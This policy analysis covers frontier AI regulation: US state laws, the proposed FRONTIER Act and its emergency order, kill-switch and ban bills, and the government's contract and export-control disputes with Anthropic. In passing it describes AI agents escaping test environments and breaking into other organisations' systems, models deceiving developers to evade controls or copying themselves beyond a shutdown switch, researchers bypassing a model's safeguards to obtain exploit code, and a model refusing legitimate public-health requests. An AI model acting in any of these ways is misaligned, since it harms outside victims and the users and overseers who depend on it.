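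China's record gives less support to critics of regulation. Its companies must pass an assessment before they open a chatbot to the public, yet the regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, and Chinese developers make some of the world's best open models. Their success doesn't show that the rules are harmless, because they also get state support and face little foreign competition at home. They might have done even better without the filing system.

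The tests cost little. A thousand attempts at the price of a typical run on AISI's harder range would cost less than $200,000. Staff, outside evaluators and lawyers cost more, and a delayed launch could cost much more than all of them. But the EU's rules for frontier models don't require a waiting period, so delays come mainly from a company's own caution or uncertainty about the law.

That uncertainty can hurt European customers even if investment doesn't fall. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a new model that could handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation. A hospital that gets a useful product a year late goes without its benefits for that year.

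The evidence from South Korea is mostly about confusion over the law. In a survey by the Startup Alliance, an industry group, shortly before the AI Basic Act took effect, 98% of AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. That is a good reason to have a grace period and give small companies clearer instructions, but it does little to undermine the case for the safety duty, since few start-ups could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

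## US state laws and the bills before Congress

No federal law requires American developers to test a frontier model before selling it. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws for frontier developers, which mostly require companies to publish their safety practices and report safety incidents. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would give federal officials much more power to restrict models, ranging from a 45-day suspension to an outright ban, but none has become law.

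### What the states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing or modifying such a model, the developer must publish a report on its capabilities, its intended uses and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies and addresses those risks.

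The company must report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. It must also give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns, and the law protects them from retaliation.

SB 53 has no compulsory test or pass mark. A company could publish an alarming assessment and still release the model if its own framework allowed it. The law relies on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment and on someone noticing when a company doesn't follow its framework.

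New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers much the same large companies as California's law. They must publish a safety framework, register with the state and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, will oversee them.

Illinois' SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an equivalent requirement. Both let a developer describe its own conduct without an outside check, though the attorney general can sue if the description is false.

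California's 2026 laws on outside verification, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with who does the checking. AB 1405 started as a bill to make AI auditors register with the state, and SB 813 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify developers' safety. Some quality control is sensible because outside testers make mistakes too. One misconfigured the test in which Meta's model broke into another company's systems.

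The table compares the California and New York laws with the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, above the same revenue line | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties in two steps, by revenue and AI spending |
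| **What they publish** | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework | Safety framework; report on each new model; audit findings |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, plus 24 hours to tell the police if lives are at risk |
| **Outside audit** | None | None | Every year |
| **Who enforces it** | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in |
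| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

The state fines are tiny for the companies they cover. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. At that rate, it takes in $1 million every 26 minutes and the $3 million of New York's fine in under an hour and a half. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for OpenAI, 200 times New York's.

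A daily fine is harder to ignore, since a company that broke one duty in the FRONTIER Act for a year could owe $365 million, equal to 1.8% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Even the state fines probably matter more than their size alone would, because a company that lies in a public safety report also has to explain itself to customers and investors.

Other states have been copying California's SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast, Utah's failed bill used the same compute threshold, $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline. It would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots and allowed whistleblowers to sue. A company already complying with SB 53 would have had some extra work in Utah, but would not have needed a new safety programme.

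### Who would check what under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft they released in June. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the core of that draft without its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

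Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one below:

- **Every frontier developer**, meaning anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 operations or begun to, must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- **A large developer** has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the department and hire an independent auditor every year.
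- **A very large developer** has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safety work continuously.

FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the verifier, who carries out the continuous assessment, judges whether the company's safety practices are good enough. If a company's framework promised only one afternoon of testing, the company could pass the audit by testing for an afternoon, but the verifier could object that this is far too short.

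The spending test is a good idea because a laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a dangerous model before it has much to sell. A threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would miss that laboratory. Under the bill, however, a laboratory with almost no sales would still be exempt from everything above the first tier.

The test the verifier has to apply is more troubling. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would refuse that bet, especially those who would suffer the damage and get little of the benefit. The verifier would also need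 a credible estimate of that probability, which nobody yet knows how to produce.

Keith reports that Matt Schruers, the technology lobbyist who debated state laws in Washington on 1 December, said lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standard. Schruers suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

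The FRONTIER Act addresses Fiefia's worry in several ways. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But developers would still choose their verifiers, so a strict one might struggle to win its next contract. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where willful misconduct led to death or serious injury. That should make more firms willing to do the work, but it would also reduce the legal risk of a careless assessment.

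The bill handles failed tests better than the EU's AI Act does. A "critical safety incident" includes losing control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk, whether or not the model is on sale. Large developers would also send the department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A company whose agents broke out of a test would therefore find it hard to argue that the law didn't apply yet. It would have to report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. A developer with poor monitoring could therefore still report late without breaking the law.

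The bill would weaken over time because the Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 computation threshold but not lower it. Only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computation.

The verifiers would also start late, after companies have replaced today's models several times. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027 and officials met every deadline, the duty might begin early in 2029, with the first assessment due up to six months later.

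The June draft included protections for employees who report safety problems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill has no such section. California's protections would probably remain in force, since the bill would not override state rules on that subject.

### The emergency order

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would be the first American power written specifically for stopping a dangerous model. The process runs as follows:

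1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts up to 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.
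4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn it as arbitrary or unlawful.

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, so the power does not depend on the government discovering the danger itself. This matters because the bill does not require the government to test models before release.

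A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, excluding falls in share prices. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving help with a weapon beyond what is publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If a model caused a hundred separate $50 million thefts, none would reach the threshold, even though the harm would total $5 billion.

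The order would cost a company far more than the fines. A company that earned $20 billion a year from one model would lose about $2.5 billion in revenue during a 45-day suspension. Developers could fairly object that the Secretary who issued the order, or someone the Secretary appoints, would also conduct the hearing. Courts could not intervene before a final order except on constitutional grounds. The short time limits make this process easier to defend, and a judge who took three months to schedule a hearing would be of little use in an emergency.

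The bill would also limit the government's power. The emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue an official who used another law for that purpose. In June the administration put two Anthropic models under export controls. Under this bill, it would have had to give a different reason or follow the steps above. Developers who object to improvised government pressure might accept a good deal of paperwork in return for that protection.

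An order would be least effective against a model whose weights are already public. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded a copy.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Most of the argument about the FRONTIER Act has been over its effect on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports immediate objections to the three-year freeze in the June draft. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn existing state protections into a federal ceiling. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the draft as the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but considers it harmful on balance because it overrides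 state laws.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override to three subjects: safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, set conditions for their own purchases and regulate how businesses use AI. The revision also removed the three-year limit, which would make the override permanent. Carson's group, ARI, welcomed the revision but called for further changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

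The July wording is also ambiguous. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas. California could argue that SB 53 isn't new, because it was in force before the federal law. But Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause, so the sponsors evidently meant to include them. Companies would want Congress to settle the question before anyone sues.

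On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast. The federal law would override state rules weaker than its own and leave stronger ones in place. This is easy to apply to incident reports. If the bill kept its 72-hour deadline, that would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state that required reports within 48 hours could keep its rule.

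Other comparisons would be harder. For example, a state might require an audit every two years and publish the whole report, while the federal law required an audit every year but let the company black out parts of the report. With no full text available at the end of November, it was not clear who would decide which law was more protective.

The change also undermines the bargain behind the bill. In July, Trahan said the bill would give the largest developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office. If the national standard were only a minimum, those developers would still have to keep track of the strictest state's rules. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

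For frontier safety, a federal floor still looks like the better rule, because if federal officials set the standards too low, states could set stricter ones. The cost of complying with differing state laws falls mainly on small firms selling ordinary AI products, which the FRONTIER Act barely affects.

Trahan's rewrite would also require more incident reporting, and developers would have to disclose and submit to audits of "recursive self-improvement", which means AI doing most of the work of developing its own successors. Annual audits are poorly suited to this, because the worry is that a lot could change between them.

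### The other federal bills

Among the rival proposals, liability bills would rely on the courts. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents, and Trahan's CLAIM Act has a similar aim, according to Crowell & Moring. A lawsuit can compensate a company like Hugging Face after an attack, and the threat of one may make a developer more careful. But a lawsuit can't stop a model, and it is worth little if the damage exceeds what the developer can pay.

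Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Lieu's office, lists fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earn their companies at least $500 million a year.

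A shutdown switch works well for a model running in the developer's own data centre. It would be much less useful against an agent that had copied itself elsewhere, which is one of the cases people want a switch for.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain AI models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. Companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would override state AI laws.

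This would come closer to licensing than the FRONTIER Act does, because officials could act before anyone outside the company had used the model. But the company could still release the model unless someone objected, so an understaffed office would let most models through.

The negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, and Cruz said he was focusing on biological and nuclear threats. They had not published a text by mid-September. Thune and Cruz have since lost the majority that let them decide which bills reached the Senate floor, so Klobuchar can probably ask for more in January.

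The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

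What the ban covers depends on whether a system must meet all the criteria in the definition or only some. Models on sale in 2026 already write software for AI developers, and several have broken into real organisations' systems, so the ban would cover existing products if meeting some of the criteria were enough. If a system had to meet them all, the ban might not apply to any model until one had resisted being switched off, which is late to discover the problem. Supporters would answer that companies should not be building systems that come close to meeting the definition, in which case the pause on advanced development matters more than the definition itself.

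| Proposal | Power over a model | Who would hold it | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict it in an emergency | Commerce Secretary | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Review it before release and recommend changes that the developer must generally make | National Security Agency | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a shutdown after a catastrophic incident | Homeland Security Secretary | Introduced in the House |
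| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Block its release | Undecided | Under negotiation in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced development | Set by the law itself, until a new agency exists | Introduced in both chambers |

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, outlined another bill in November. Beyer also helps lead a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, whose members plan to write and advance AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when a system malfunctions.

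### Who wants mandatory testing

In June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI, which already examines OpenAI's models by agreement. A company that already cooperates loses little if its competitors have to do the same.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model if CAISI misses its deadline. The institute concludes that this check is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. By May 2026 CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations, or about two a month since its first agreements with developers. If five laboratories each released an important model every two months, CAISI would need to complete 30 evaluations a year on deadline while continuing its work on Chinese models. On its present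 budget, some models would probably be released legally without being tested.

The institute also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to check. This is a good objection to the FRONTIER Act, which would create a licensing system for verifiers to supervise a handful of companies. The main argument for private verifiers is that they can charge developers enough to pay the people CAISI loses to those companies, without waiting for Congress to raise a budget. In addition to testing, the institute would make companies liable for severe harm, and would not give them blanket protection in return for taking part.

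In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed going beyond pre-release tests by embedding outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally. The first proposal resembles what the FRONTIER Act would require of the largest developers, whose verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. Industry coordination probably needs the government's help, since competitors who agree to slow down may violate antitrust law. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI cannot check a company that declines to have them, which is a practical argument for turning the promise into a legal duty.

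The industry's trade groups are more cautious. When the White House published its legislative framework in March, Schruers warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". His association, CCIA, was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in July praising her bill. Some business leaders would go further than the trade groups, including the Leadership Now Project, which wants mandatory incident reports, AI liability rules and government authority to halt the release of models that pose catastrophic risks.

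Critics on the other side suspect that the large companies like these bills because they benefit from them. A statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the June draft a "giveaway to the AI industry and a handful of trillion-dollar companies". One complaint is that rules protect incumbents, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions in revenue and a newcomer can't. The tiers in the FRONTIER Act mostly address that. A newcomer that had just crossed the compute threshold would have to publish a report on each model and disclose incidents, while the requirements for audits and verifiers would apply to companies that had spent at least a billion dollars.

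The other complaint is that the companies gain by escaping state law. That was fair to say of the June draft, which would have broadly frozen state rules in exchange for untested federal duties. It applies less to the July bill and would hardly apply to a bill with a federal floor. If the large developers still support Trahan's version once the text appears, the complaint will be harder to defend.

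### The next Congress

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Every unfinished bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one.

Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Trump could still veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. A law that Trump opposes is therefore unlikely, and a deal like the one that produced the permitting law in December is more realistic.

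Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which asked Congress to protect children, stop electricity costs from surging, and set a single national standard, among other things. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he doubts they could do this and also convince their voters that the law meets all their concerns. Trahan's rewrite moves away from a single national standard, which may please her party but make the president less likely to sign it.

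Democrats, too, were divided as of early December over which ideas belonged in a final law and whether it should override state laws. They also disagree about who should write it. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined to rule out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A special panel might move faster than several committees that each control part of the subject, but it would first have to hire staff.

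Public opinion favours action. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, is more optimistic about a federal law than she was a year ago and sees "real dealmaking potential". Her institute has an interest in the outcome, but she has a point that states are putting pressure on Congress by passing their own laws.

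The elections also changed who might enforce a federal law. The July bill would let state attorneys general sue developers for violations, and Democrats have just won that office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. However, if the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to pause. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a developer could file its own case and settle it cheaply.

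## Pressure through contracts, export licences and existing law

Even without an AI safety law, the US government can pressure developers because it buys AI, licenses exports, and enforces consumer and criminal law. In 2026 it used its buying and licensing powers against Anthropic. The company lost Pentagon business because it would not drop two restrictions on its models, and a few months later it had to take its two newest models offline for 18 days.

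| Lever | Legal basis | Who decides | What a company can lose | How it can fight back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing rules | The government's right to set terms when it buys | The agency buying the product | The contract | Protest a breach of procurement rules |
| Supply-chain designation | Two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The defence secretary, for Pentagon work | Pentagon work, including sales through contractors | Sue in federal court |
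| Export licensing | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department | Foreign customers, and possibly all customers | Apply for a licence, or sue on limited grounds |
| General law | Consumer protection, computer-crime and negligence law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), prosecutors and courts | Money, freedom to run its business as it likes, and in criminal cases liberty for its staff | Contest the case in court |

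### What the Pentagon asks of its suppliers

An agency can write a condition into a contract much faster than Congress can pass a law, though the condition binds only companies that want the business. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A supplier that accepts the clause gives up its own list of forbidden uses.

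This rule removes a developer's safety restrictions. The government could also use its contracts to require outside testing or prompt reporting of incidents. A Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers would partly do this, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The AI Action Plan of 2025 proposed another condition, that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias.

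A company that rejects a contract's terms normally loses only the sale. Anthropic had a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The demand and the refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person deciding to.

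Anthropic objected partly on technical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet do these things reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. The two bans were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

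Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their cloud services and all work for the Pentagon, so the ban could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing a $200 million contract.

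The Justice Department later retreated from the broadest version. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists the assurances the Justice Department gave in court, including that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and work for other federal agencies.

### Two rulings on the designation

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not met the definition of a supply-chain risk in § 3252.

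The government's evidence was weak. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The Pentagon had relied on the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into its models after delivery, but abandoned it in court. It also kept negotiating with the company it had portrayed as a saboteur, telling Anthropic after the ban that they were "very close" to a deal.

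On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under § 4713 by two votes to one. The majority held that this law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges did not dispute the California findings, but they did not think the government needed to prove a bad motive.

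The practical worry is reasonable. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. A military unit might not have time for that. This is a good reason to buy a different model, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude on any Pentagon project. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law does not cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

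National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that, under the majority's reading, agencies could now use the law against other domestic companies whose restrictions get in their way. Many software suppliers limit how customers may use their products, and a developer that wants Pentagon work has a reason to drop such limits before being asked.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

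In the meantime, the § 4713 designation stands, so the California victory has not restored Anthropic's Pentagon business. Contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the department, but the appeals ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

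### Export licences for chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which sensitive goods and technologies need an export licence. Its best-known AI controls cover advanced chips. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. In November it issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. It also added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of foreign firms that face special licence requirements.

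Withholding an export licence can cost a chipmaker billions in sales and slow down a foreign AI developer. It does little to make an American developer test its models, because chips sold in the United States don't need an export licence.

Commerce can also act without publishing a new rule, by sending a company a private "is informed" letter to notify it that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In June 2026 the department sent one to Anthropic about AI models.

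### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

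On 12 June, Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. It therefore switched off both models for everyone.

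The evidence that Fable posed an unusual danger was weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, according to the Miami Herald.

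Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Commerce let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Its intervention led to a safety fix, but the problem was apparently minor.

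Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to do this. Its export rules cover the "release" of technology, but a customer who sends Fable a question never receives the model's code or weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control. A pending bill would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that some members of Congress think the department doesn't already have it.

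Commerce's best reply may be that a foreign developer could obtain part of the technology without copying the weights. In a process called distillation, the developer would send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because, under the export rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program doesn't count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict users from every country.

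Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, well before an ordinary lawsuit could have reached a final ruling. Such controls are also hard to challenge because the export law exempts licensing decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a company generally has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

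Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). A single department could therefore take a product off the world market in an evening, based on evidence it had not shown the company in writing.

### Consumer protection and computer crime

The FTC can investigate almost any company that may have treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. On 30 September it confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and in mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. When the agency confirmed the inquiry, it had not said whether it had found any violation, Keith (2026) reported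 in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

Deception is probably the easier case to make. If a company told customers that it kept its agents securely contained while its own records showed repeated escapes, the FTC could compare the promise with the records without deciding how safe a frontier model should be. But a company that had promised very little would be harder to accuse of deception, so the law may lead developers to write more cautious marketing.

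The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It can seek an order that restricts the company's conduct, which the company may challenge in court, and then seek fines if the company breaks the order. FTC enforcement is therefore a slow way to deal with a dangerous model. State officials can act separately, and eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law at about the same time as the subpoenas.

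Computer-crime law seems better suited to agents that break into other organisations' systems. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows both prosecutions and lawsuits by victims. But its offences generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. An engineer who started a test in a supposedly sealed environment may not have intended to access anyone's computer, and the agent cannot be a defendant.

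Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force allowed developers no such excuse in October. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites, MeriTalk reported. That principle is sensible, but it isn't in the computer-crime statute. The argument about intent weakens with each incident, though, because a developer that keeps running the same poorly sealed test can hardly claim to be surprised by the result.

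A victim could instead sue for negligence, which suits an accident much better. The victim would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. It would be hard to show what reasonable care means because no court has settled how well a company must contain an AI agent. Federal guidance on incidents and the companies' own safety frameworks could help a judge decide, though neither is binding. The AI liability bills now before Congress would make some of these cases easier to bring.

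### Whether a developer can really refuse a review

Spencer Fane calls the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 "coercive in practice", because officials can use export controls backed by criminal penalties. The government's roles also overlap. The Commerce Department contains both CAISI and the export bureau, and the NSA director, who decides which models the order covers, heads an agency within the Pentagon.

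The terms that ended the Fable suspension are the best evidence for this view. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, which included working with the government on protocols for future releases. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models. The company may still be legally free to refuse a review of its next model, but refusing could look like a breach, and the letter doesn't define a breach or give Anthropic a right to a hearing.

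OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 when officials asked, but it complained that such government reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

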